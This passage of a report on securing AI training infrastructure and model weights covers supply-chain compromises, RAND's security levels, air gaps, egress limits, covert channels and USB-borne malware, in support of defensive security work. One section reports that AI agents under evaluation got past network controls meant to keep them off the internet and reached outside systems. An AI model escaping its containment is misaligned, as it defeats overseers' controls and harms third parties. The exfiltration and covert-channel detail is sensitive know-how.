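Sharing a cluster also makes it harder to respond to an attack. A security team can disconnect a suspicious office computer and interrupt only one person's work, but disconnecting part of a cluster may stop several teams' experiments, or a training run that has occupied thousands of chips for weeks.

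An engineer may copy a checkpoint to another server to test it, a colleague may copy it again for fine-tuning, and each new location has its own permissions. Hawkins points out that the storage behind a training platform collects output from every experiment, including fully trained models. The company may guard the official copy well but forget a temporary one. RAND therefore regards keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections, and expects developers to do this from SL2. At SL3, fewer people can access the weights, and they do so through software that lets them use a model without receiving the file.

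Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed an entire storage account when they published a link on the code-hosting site GitHub so that others could download some open models. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and thousands of internal messages. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models that other people were downloading. The security company Wiz found the problem in 2023 and reported it to Microsoft, which said that the exposure had not affected customer data. The link should have given read-only access to the intended files and expired soon. Staff could create such links on their own, and Microsoft had no central way to track them.

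### Borrowed software

A training program typically uses dozens of open-source packages, and those packages use others. Each can run code on the machine where a researcher installs it. At SL3, RAND wants software that handles weights to use as little outside code as possible, and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd's remark that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Machine-learning teams have an incentive to use more outside code, because new methods often arrive as new packages, which teams have to install if they want to try the methods quickly.

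PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, suffered an attack of this kind in December 2022. Its nightly version, an experimental build with the latest changes, depended on a package from PyTorch's own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the installation program installed the public copy instead. For about five days, people who installed the nightly version on Linux received software that collected files and system information from their machines. The stable version was unaffected. The installation process lacked a rule fixing the source of each package and a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change.

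Attackers have since compromised genuine packages too. In April 2026, two releases of PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training code, contained code that appeared to steal credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advice to replace every exposed password and key and rebuild affected machines from a clean state. The maintainers had not yet established how the attackers got in, so it is unclear which control failed.

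Large AI companies are exposed to the same attacks, including through software unrelated to machine learning. In May 2026 two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded a malicious version of TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai Hulud supply chain attack* reported that the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. OpenAI had not finished deploying newer protections against malicious packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised production systems or intellectual property.

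### The two LiteLLM compromises

The most fully documented case of 2026 involves LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects programs to AI models from many companies. Attackers published malicious versions of it on PyPI in March and again in October.

The March attack came through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the newest version of Trivy each time it ran, so when attackers published a malicious version, the system installed it. The attackers obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM packages and used it to release versions that stole credentials from anyone who installed them. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* identifies the missing controls as version pinning, which fixes the exact version to install, and a checksum.

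PyPI withdrew the malicious versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) uses this number to estimate how many users always take the newest release. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so over 152 minutes:

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 installations, and 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46 per cent

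Nearly half the installations during those hours therefore had no fixed version and took the newest one. The estimate is rough because traffic varies during the day and many downloads come from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly.

One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and has OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its customers. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. An extortion group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code, and unconfirmed reports said that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).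 An AI developer can therefore lose training secrets through a supplier even if nobody enters its own network. Months later, in August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported researchers' estimate that the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and digital signatures on container images (ready-to-run copies of the software). These changes addressed the weaknesses behind the March attack, but the October attackers used a different route.

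The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack on a company's internal tool for running AI agents. In May an employee had accidentally published a file containing the tool's master key. The company noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the organisation owner's account and gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens.

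Before that week, a release needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. To publish fixes faster, LiteLLM had just relaxed this rule and allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code, then used the two stolen tokens to start and approve a release. Any of three ordinary controls could have stopped or greatly limited the attack: revoking the leaked key, giving the agents' token only the permissions it needed, or keeping the office-device rule. The attacker also deleted records of the activity, which is why logs should be stored separately.

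The digital signatures did not help, because the company's own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). A signature shows which system produced a file, but not whether that system was working from the right code.

Users downloaded the October version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times in roughly two hours (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could reach. Such access would suit criminals who run AI services at a victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

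PyPI mainly advises users to keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of every package, and to set a cooldown, which blocks releases less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have kept both malicious versions of LiteLLM off a machine, since PyPI removed them within hours. But it would also delay urgent security fixes, and RAND wants updates to become more frequent at each higher security level. PyPI suggests exempting releases that fix known flaws. Cooldowns also depend on somebody finding the malicious code before the wait ends. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the March release, the first after 79 minutes. If most users waited three days, PyPI would have to rely more on the security researchers who scan new packages.

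### Government guidance on AI data and systems

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, including CISA and the FBI, lists ten practices for protecting AI data. The agencies recommend checking and signing data on arrival, calculating a checksum for each dataset, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. An append-only record, where people can add entries but not change old ones, shows how the data developed. The agencies also advise classifying data by sensitivity, encrypting it, running regular risk assessments, and securely erasing drives before reusing them.

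Most of these practices are common in other kinds of computing, but the scale of training data makes some of them laborious. To follow the guidance fully, a developer would need a signed record of each lasting change to a dataset and of the program that made it. After an attack, the developer could use these records to find which models were trained on the altered data.

The agencies also suggest that buyers of data or models ask for a formal certificate that the material contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly certify a dataset containing a few hundred undiscovered poisoned documents.

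They wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. NIST has since begun a broader guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its general framework for managing cyber risk to AI. The guide divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The December 2025 text was a preliminary draft, open to comments until 30 January 2026. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile* [sic], lists the status as reviewing comments.

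### Whether AI infrastructure is just cloud infrastructure

Developers have good reason to treat a training system as an ordinary cloud system with unusually expensive processors. Microsoft's researchers shared too much of a storage account, Ray's users left a service open to the internet, and LiteLLM failed to revoke a leaked key. Any software company could have made these mistakes, and well-known controls would have prevented them. Several of the experts RAND consulted regarded fundamentals such as zero trust and secure software development as critical at SL2 and above. Basic measures such as keeping passwords out of notebooks should come before spending on exotic AI defences.

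After an ordinary breach, a company can change its passwords and rebuild its machines from clean copies. These steps do not disable a stolen copy of a model's weights or remove behaviour that a model has learned from altered data. A scanner that looks for malicious code may also miss a poisoned document, because it can be plain text.

Machine-learning researchers' working habits differ in degree from those in other fields. Other programmers also install many packages and want broad access, and office documents can also contain harmful code. But machine-learning teams also share clusters and handle very valuable files, so one careless permission can expose more.

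AI developers have an advantage over most cloud companies because they can put model weights behind a narrow interface without stopping much of their work. A bank's staff, by contrast, need to read customer records to do their jobs.

RAND's overviews of its security levels reflect this shift towards protecting weights. At SL1, 5 of the listed measures protect weights directly and 17 protect the network and other assets. Of the measures added at SL3, 17 protect weights directly and 8 protect the network and other assets. Some of the measures for weights are conventional, such as guarding the data centre, but others make sense only for a model, such as limiting how many questions one account can ask to prevent anyone from reconstructing the model from its answers. A developer worried mainly about opportunistic criminals can get most of what it needs from good cloud security, but one that also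 wants to withstand insiders and organised criminal groups has to design part of its protection around the weights.

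## Network isolation and limits on data leaving

Developers can help protect model weights by disconnecting the machines that hold them from other networks. A server with no internet connection cannot install a malicious package from PyPI or upload a checkpoint to an outsider's account. But someone still has to bring in data and code for training and take out the results. The developer has to decide how each of these crosses the boundary, and an attacker could use any of the crossings.

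### Four degrees of isolation

| Arrangement | How data gets in | How code updates get in | How results get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented network | Over the developer's own network, through a firewall | Directly from the code repository | Over the same network, to approved machines |
| Restricted enclave | Through a few checked entry points | After testing and signing | Through a narrow interface, often with a cap on the amount |
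| One-way link (data diode) | Through the link if it points inward, otherwise on portable media | The same way as data | Through the link if it points outward, otherwise on portable media |
| Full air gap | On portable media, after screening | On portable media, after screening | On portable media, after people approve the transfer |

A segmented network depends on its firewall, which filters traffic between zones, and one wrong rule can open a path that everyone believes is closed.

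A restricted enclave is a zone with much stricter rules, usually built around the weights. RAND describes two ways for researchers to work with an enclave at SL3. In the first, they can use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. These reviews are difficult because a function that looks harmless can expose the whole model. For example, if a function returns any single weight on request, an engineer could call it once for every weight and collect them all. In the second, researchers can run any code, but an egress limit caps how much data can leave the enclave.

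A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending a signal back, so a software error cannot reverse it. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it has to include extra copies or error-correcting codes. A diode pointing into the training system keeps weights from leaving by that route, but poisoned documents can still come in. A diode pointing outward can provide the hardware protection for logs that RAND calls for at SL4, because an intruder cannot reach back through it to edit them.

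With a full air gap, people carry all data in and out by hand, usually on portable drives. RAND includes a small air-gapped room as a third option at SL3. Engineers can use the weights freely in the room, whose computers have no outside connections, but security measures keep storage devices from entering or leaving. The engineers can take out only what they remember or write on paper.

### Why training is easier to isolate than a public service

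Most of the inputs to a training run are ready before it starts. A developer can load the data and code, disconnect the cluster and leave it running for weeks. During that time, staff outside need little more than measurements of its progress. The largest K2 model took 450,000 steps to pre-train. If the cluster had recorded a kilobyte of measurements at every step, the log would have totaled 450 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the finished weights.

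Some later stages need more outside contact. A model that learns to use a search engine, for example, needs either an internet connection or a large collection of web pages stored inside the boundary. The finished weights also have to leave if the developer wants to run the model anywhere else.

A public service must accept text from strangers and send back answers all day. If a million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the answers would total 4 gigabytes a day, or nearly 1.5 terabytes a year. That is about twice the size of the largest K2 model. A connection with that much capacity could also carry the weights out, perhaps disguised as answers.

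For SL5, RAND expected developers to use a completely isolated network for training and for any research that needs direct access to the weights. For serving, it proposed a new device based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies use for their most sensitive cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights and run the model but have no function for releasing the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

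### What SL4 and SL5 require

At SL4, RAND wants the weights kept in a "protected setup", which can be a single machine or a whole data centre, physically separate from other systems. Every connection out of it goes through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs, and staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines inside. SL4 also limits the total data leaving through all network connections, whereas the SL3 limit covers only some ways of using the weights. Hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, enforces the SL4 limit. RAND suggests a yearly maximum of 5 per cent of the size of the weights, but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately. It doubts that a standard cloud service could meet these requirements.

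At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means, including on paper. Several people have to approve each removal, and the disc or drive that carries the data must be too small to hold a hundredth of the weights. Nobody may connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault, even if the system is down.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning this outline into a detailed standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They write that the group's members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

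The draft describes one isolated network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary systems. It can link several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, so engineers would not have to live near a remote data centre. But each site must meet the same physical standard. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone.

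The inner zones, called Weight Enclaves, hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave stays within one building and can exchange only a limited amount of data with the outer network. Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves "air-gapped", although people outside can send code to them and use the models. In the above table's terms, they are restricted enclaves inside an air-gapped network.

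New data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Programs screen it for poisoning and other harmful content, and staff review some or all of what the programs flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and ask developers to invest in research on better methods.

Code must be tested and digitally signed before it can run in a Weight Enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, which rules out the notebooks that many researchers use. Researchers can try out unreviewed code in isolated environments with few permissions on the outer network. AI models that design and run their own experiments would also use these environments.

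The limit on data leaving an enclave is a serious problem for developers who train one model at several sites. Each site computes changes to the weights and sends them to the others. DiLoCo, an algorithm described in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, reduces this traffic by letting each site work alone for perhaps 100 steps before sharing its changes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) But an exchange still normally includes one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Under RAND's cap of 5 per cent a year, a single exchange would take 20 years, and a connection fast enough for this kind of training would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal the model.

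Thiergart and colleagues therefore require developers to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media. They speculate that sites could exchange changes this way once a day during reinforcement learning, but say that training across several sites may be infeasible. They are not sure that even the ordinary links between sites can withstand an attack by a state. The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

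The draft is mainly intended for a company that uses its best models for its own research, so it largely avoids the problem of serving the public. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) said it was an open question whether an SL5 system could run models for users at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partly positive answer. It describes SL5 buildings that only run trained models, using data diodes, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, but it now concludes that developers could build these data centres today with proven technology. They would have limited connections and fixed software, so they would not suit a chatbot with a hundred million users. RAND instead recommends them for national security, emergency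 response and pilot projects.

Developers of ordinary services are more likely to rely on confidential computing. Irregular, a security company, has published a white paper with Anthropic on how to design such systems. Current chips do not meet the Task Force's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection. Chip makers also do not promise that confidential computing features will stop physical attacks on the hardware.

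### How long a theft would take

The reasoning behind egress limits is simple:

time = size ÷ rate

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, a thief could copy it in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 100 bits per second, copying it would take about 5,000 years.

| Rate | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed weights (500 GB) | Short document (30 kB) | 256-bit key |
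|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Under a second | Under a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | Under a second | Under a second |
| 25 kilobits per second (5% of the full weights a year) | 20 years | 5 years | 10 seconds | Under a second |
| 100 bits per second | 5,000 years | 1,300 years | 40 minutes | 2.6 seconds |

The second column is too optimistic, because a thief does not need a perfect copy. RAND points out that models still perform fairly well when each weight takes up only 4 bits. Compressing a 16-bit model to 4 bits cuts both its size and the time needed to steal it by three-quarters. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only a few of which process each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the compressed weights is 125 gigabytes, which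 a thief could take in about 15 months at 25 kilobits per second, compared with 20 years for the full uncompressed model.

RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their actual size. For the 2-terabyte model, the SL4 cap would then fall from 100 gigabytes a year to 10, and stealing the 125 gigabytes would take more than 12 years. Better compression would shorten that time again, so a limit that was safe when it was set may not stay safe.

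RAND's own examples show how easily a limit can be too loose. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests letting out a total of less than 1 per cent of the model per year. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 accounts used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, more than the entire compressed model. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take that model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 10 months. SL5 also allows 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 a year, so much of the protection at that level has to come from human approval of each removal.

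RAND appears to confuse bits with bytes in another example. It equates a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is nearly 900. Copying the full model would still take over 500 years at the correct rate, so the error matters little here. In a real system, an error of this size could mean that a theft expected to take ten years would take little more than one.

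How long a delay needs to last depends on what the thief wants. A rival company may have little use for a five-year-old model. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, was more worried about people who would use a stolen model to cause serious harm. He told Rodriguez and Harris in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) that a model that can help someone do something terrible is still dangerous after better ones appear.

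### Whether limits hinder legitimate work

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and said developers could introduce them without much disruption. Others thought they did not work and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND did not settle the question or report which experts held which view.

How much a limit on outgoing data hinders research depends heavily on the work. A researcher who asks a model questions and reads the answers needs very little data, but one who studies the model's internal calculations may need an enormous amount. Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token with 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number. Saving all these numbers for one token takes 2 megabytes, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 2 gigabytes, twice the monthly quota in RAND's example.

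The researcher could do the analysis inside the enclave and take out only a graph or a summary. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this approach generally and also suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. But a developer would have to put more tools inside the enclave and rewrite some of them. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying how models work currently has full access to the weights. Each added tool gives the security team more code to check.

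All of these proposals depend on the weights being far larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. RAND warns that egress limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous, and Thiergart and colleagues say that developers would then need other controls. This condition could also fail if models produce far more output. A company that runs thousands of AI agents all day, for example, may need to move more text out of an enclave in a month than a chatbot once produced in a year.

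### Covert channels, keys and small secrets

Even a computer with no network connection gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and its electricity use varies with the calculations it performs. A physical effect that accidentally reveals information is called a side channel. Nevo's example was RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Some versions use different amounts of power for multiplying two numbers and for squaring one, so someone who measures the computer's power use can work out the secret key.

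A covert channel is a hidden path that someone uses on purpose. An attacker who has already put malicious software on an isolated machine may use one to send data out as a physical signal. RAND lists published research in which software made a computer's speakers emit ultrasound, turned an internal cable into a radio transmitter, and produced Wi-Fi signals from the memory circuits. Removing the speakers prevents the ultrasound method, and shielding the room against radio waves makes the other two much harder.

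These paths are usually slow, and many experts consider them useless for stealing a whole model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that defenders should take advantage of this slowness. Blocking every possible signal is extremely expensive, but limiting leaks to a few thousand bits per second could be much cheaper. The paper considers how inspectors could stop a hostile state from secretly using a data centre for forbidden work, rather than how to prevent theft. At such low speeds, the data centre could not take part in ordinary training with computers elsewhere.

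The same tolerance would be dangerous for cryptographic keys, because at 100 bits per second a 256-bit key leaves in under three seconds. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a stolen backup disk, may need only the key. Slow covert channels therefore threaten keys much more than weights. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping keys inside hardware that never releases them, as Thiergart and colleagues require for the chips in a Weight Enclave, and by guarding encrypted copies as if someone might obtain the key.

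Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect algorithmic insights. A 30-kilobyte document, about ten pages of plain text, could describe a valuable training method and would take 40 minutes to send at 100 bits per second. A program of 50,000 lines might take two days. Dividing information into compartments and controlling who enters the isolated network matter more for protecting insights.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that monitor every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and calculate a short code from everything that passes. An auditor could later check what had crossed the boundary by demanding the original data and comparing it with the code. The system also includes a gateway that removes covert channels from the traffic, because the codes cannot reveal a message hidden in features such as the timing of a signal. The proposal is meant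 for checking compliance with future international agreements on AI. A company could use similar records to investigate a theft, but they would not stop data from leaving.

Limits on outgoing data have no effect on what comes in. The 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in the experiments described earlier would take up less than 2 megabytes, and a malicious change to a training program could be far smaller. A draft of NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) recommends "sometimes physical air-gapping" to keep training data untainted, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Without a network connection, an outsider has no direct way to alter files that are already inside, but an air gap doesn't help if those files were web pages poisoned before they were brought in.

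### How isolation fails in practice

An air gap is difficult to maintain for years because someone may plug a cable into the wrong socket, install a device with a forgotten wireless chip, or connect a laptop for a quick repair. Many secret government networks therefore run automatic tests, in which software inside the network regularly tries to contact a computer on the internet. These attempts should always fail, but one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year.

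That figure comes from one unnamed person, and RAND's wording doesn't make clear whether it covers one network or many. It also doesn't show that secrets escaped, since most of these connections may have been brief and unnoticed by attackers. Even so, the organisations that run classified networks have long experience of isolating computers, so an AI developer building its first air gap should expect accidental connections too and test for them from the start. RAND includes the same kind of automatic test at SL4, along with a team that looks for ways out by hand.

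Attackers can also provoke a mistake. RAND describes how someone could disrupt an important service in the hope that engineers rushing to restore it would connect outside equipment to the isolated network. The SL5 rule against such connections during a breakdown exists for this reason. The rule is expensive to follow when thousands of chips sit idle, and the people enforcing it will be under pressure to make an exception.

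OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet in an environment used to test their hacking abilities. These were the AI agents behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also reached systems used by a Modal Labs customer and an account at a third service.

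The test environment cannot have had a full air gap, because the models reached the internet over a network. OpenAI was relying on its controls to keep that route closed. This dependence on controls is the basic weakness of a segmented network, and it matters most when the software inside is searching for a way out. An evaluation that does not need the internet could run on machines with no physical route to it. The developer would then have to bring in every program and dataset by hand, which takes longer and makes it tempting to leave a connection in place.

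OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to the agents in the evaluation. The employees on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. RAND's SL4 has a stricter rule for systems that hold weights. Any traffic outside a short list of well-understood patterns raises an alert, and staff must treat it as a breach unless they establish that it is legitimate.

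OpenAI has since announced stronger network and access controls across its research systems, tighter confinement for the programs that run on them, better alerts and regular automated security tests. It is also making its incident response more centralised.

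## Removable media and physical devices

Staff at an isolated training system rely on removable media to bring in data and software updates, make repairs, and take out logs and results. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives two everyday examples from isolated industrial networks: a technician brings in an update for a device's firmware (its built-in software), or takes out the device's logs so that a specialist elsewhere can work out what went wrong.

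American drone crews had the same need in 2011. They moved map updates and mission videos between computers on removable drives, according to eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware*. The military had restricted such drives after the WikiLeaks disclosures but exempted the crews who relied on them most, at Creech, the base that controlled most drone missions, and a few other bases. That September, a security system detected a virus in the cockpits from which these crews flew the drones remotely. It was recording every key the pilots pressed. Flash drives may have spread it, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011).

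### How a drive crosses an air gap

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all the malware then known to cross air gaps. In most of these attacks, the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer through an email attachment, a malicious link or a USB worm (a program that copies itself from drive to drive). When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware added malicious code to the drive. An employee then carried the drive to an isolated machine, where the code ran, collected files and hid them on the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware there sent the files to the attackers.

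In about half the cases, data could travel only outward, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to steal. Other malware could also receive commands through the drive, but each exchange had to wait until someone carried the drive across. A few attacks involved no connected computer and seem to have relied on someone on site to prepare the drive, run the code and collect the stolen files.

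Some of the malware exploited a flaw in Windows to run without any action by the user. Some hid in a document or installer that an employee opened, and some needed an accomplice to start it. Prompt updates help against malware that exploits a known flaw, and training helps against infected documents, but neither stops an accomplice.

### The known cases

According to RAND, ESET reviewed 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) from a 15-year period, all with suspected links to states. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone inserted a removable drive.

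ESET classes all the attackers as advanced persistent threats but calls some attributions to particular groups speculative or controversial. It had no samples of three of the frameworks and knew of them only from Vault 7, a leak of documents about the CIA's hacking tools.

All 17 frameworks attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to carry data and were built for spying. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or autorun files, which tell Windows to start a program when it detects a drive. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files over the previous decade. An isolated computer gets such fixes only when someone carries them in, so it may stay vulnerable long after Microsoft publishes them.

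The true number of frameworks is probably higher, because ESET discovers much new malware through reports its products send from customers' computers, and isolated machines don't send these reports. One framework, USBStealer, dates from 2005 but became public only in 2014, according to SecurityWeek.

ESET found no confirmed real attack that used sound, radio or another covert signal to cross an air gap, though researchers keep inventing such methods in laboratories. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes one that sends data from an already infected computer by switching USB power, which changes how a connected phone charges. Such a signal might leave less evidence than files on a drive, so the lack of known cases does not prove that nobody has used one. Still, ESET's advice to deal with USB drives first fits the evidence.

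Attacks by USB drive have continued since the review. The espionage group GoldenJackal targeted isolated systems at a European government organisation between May 2022 and May 2024, according to Kratos' *Adversaries develop new tactics for breaching air gapped networks*. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reported that the group stole information from isolated government systems at least three times. In December 2025 researchers discovered a campaign by the North Korean group APT37 (Briefly's *North Korean APT Targets Air-Gapped Systems in Recent Campaign*). Two of the group's tools used removable drives to carry commands, which they hid in each drive's recycle-bin folder, according to VPNCentral's *North Korean APT37 Ruby Jumper Campaign Targets Air-Gapped Systems*.

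Ordinary criminals also spread malware by USB. *Microsoft finds USB worm that steals cryptocurrency through clipboard hijacking and Tor* (Constantin, 2026) describes a worm active since February 2026. *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (Kaspersky, 2026) reports that an old worm has resumed spreading, although police seized its infrastructure in 2019. Criminals who want cryptocurrency have little use for an isolated machine, but an employee's USB drive can still carry their worms to one.

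Japan's army keeps classified information on an isolated network and uses USB drives to bring data in. According to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), which cites army documents obtained by the newspaper Nikkei, the army received eight drives in March 2024 during relief work after an earthquake. Six carried a virus previously linked to a Chinese hacking group. The army found the virus only in February 2025, after a soldier reported a slow computer. By then people had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. The army's rules already required staff to scan drives on receipt and during use.

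### Agent.btz and Stuxnet

In November 2008 the US military found a worm called Agent.btz on two of its classified networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, according to Stilwell's *The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive*. The head of US Strategic Command suspended the use of memory sticks, thumb drives and camera memory cards that year. The incident also led to the creation of US Cyber Command, according to RAND. Some analysts attribute the worm to Turla, a hacking group often linked to Russia, but ESET notes that other experts are not convinced.

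How the worm arrived is less certain. Stilwell and RAND both repeat the popular story that someone found an infected drive in a car park, which RAND places at a base in the Middle East. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, instead traces the incident to a trip to a nearby stall to buy flash drives. Training staff to leave stray drives alone would help in the car park, but it would not stop an employee from unknowingly buying an infected drive. Preventing that takes a purchasing rule, and NIST recommends that organisations buy and manage their own drives and treat all others as untrusted.

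Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. It used at least four zero-days. One of them, a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, let it run from a USB drive without the user opening a file. It also collected information about projects in the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial equipment.

Accounts of how Stuxnet got into the enrichment plant at Natanz come from press reports. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News account in which the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside and broke into five suppliers beforehand. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer.

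If this account is right, the attackers got in because the plant needed maintenance. Someone who wanted to corrupt a training run would also only have to carry a drive in, and could leave it there.

### What happens to dropped drives

The car-park story assumes that people connect drives they find. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested this in April 2015 by leaving 297 drives around the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign campus, as they report in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. The drives held web pages disguised as photographs, exam answers or business documents. When someone opened a page on a computer with an internet connection, it loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded that the page had been opened.

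People took 290 of the drives (98 per cent) and opened files on 135 (45 per cent). The first drive was in use within six minutes, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. The researchers put the success rate between 45 and 98 per cent, because some people may have connected a drive without opening a file. The lower figure is more reliable, because the upper one assumes that everyone who took a drive connected it, and some may have handed it in or thrown it away.

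Labels such as "confidential" made no significant difference. People opened files on 29 per cent of drives with a return address, compared with 45 per cent of unlabelled ones, though chance could explain that gap. In a follow-up survey, 68 per cent of respondents said they wanted to find the owner and 18 per cent were curious. Most took no precautions, but five used a university computer or a spare machine to protect their own equipment. At an AI company, using a work computer for this purpose would put the company's systems at risk.

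These results are weak evidence of how trained staff at a security-conscious developer would behave. The subjects were students and employees at a university, and the files were harmless, so the results do not show whether an attack would have got past a computer's defences. Training would probably reduce the rate, but an attacker can drop many drives. If each drive independently had a 1 per cent chance of being connected by trained staff, an attacker who dropped 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one connection. That connection would most likely be to an office laptop, so the attacker would still have to reach the training system from there.

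### Ways into and out of a training system

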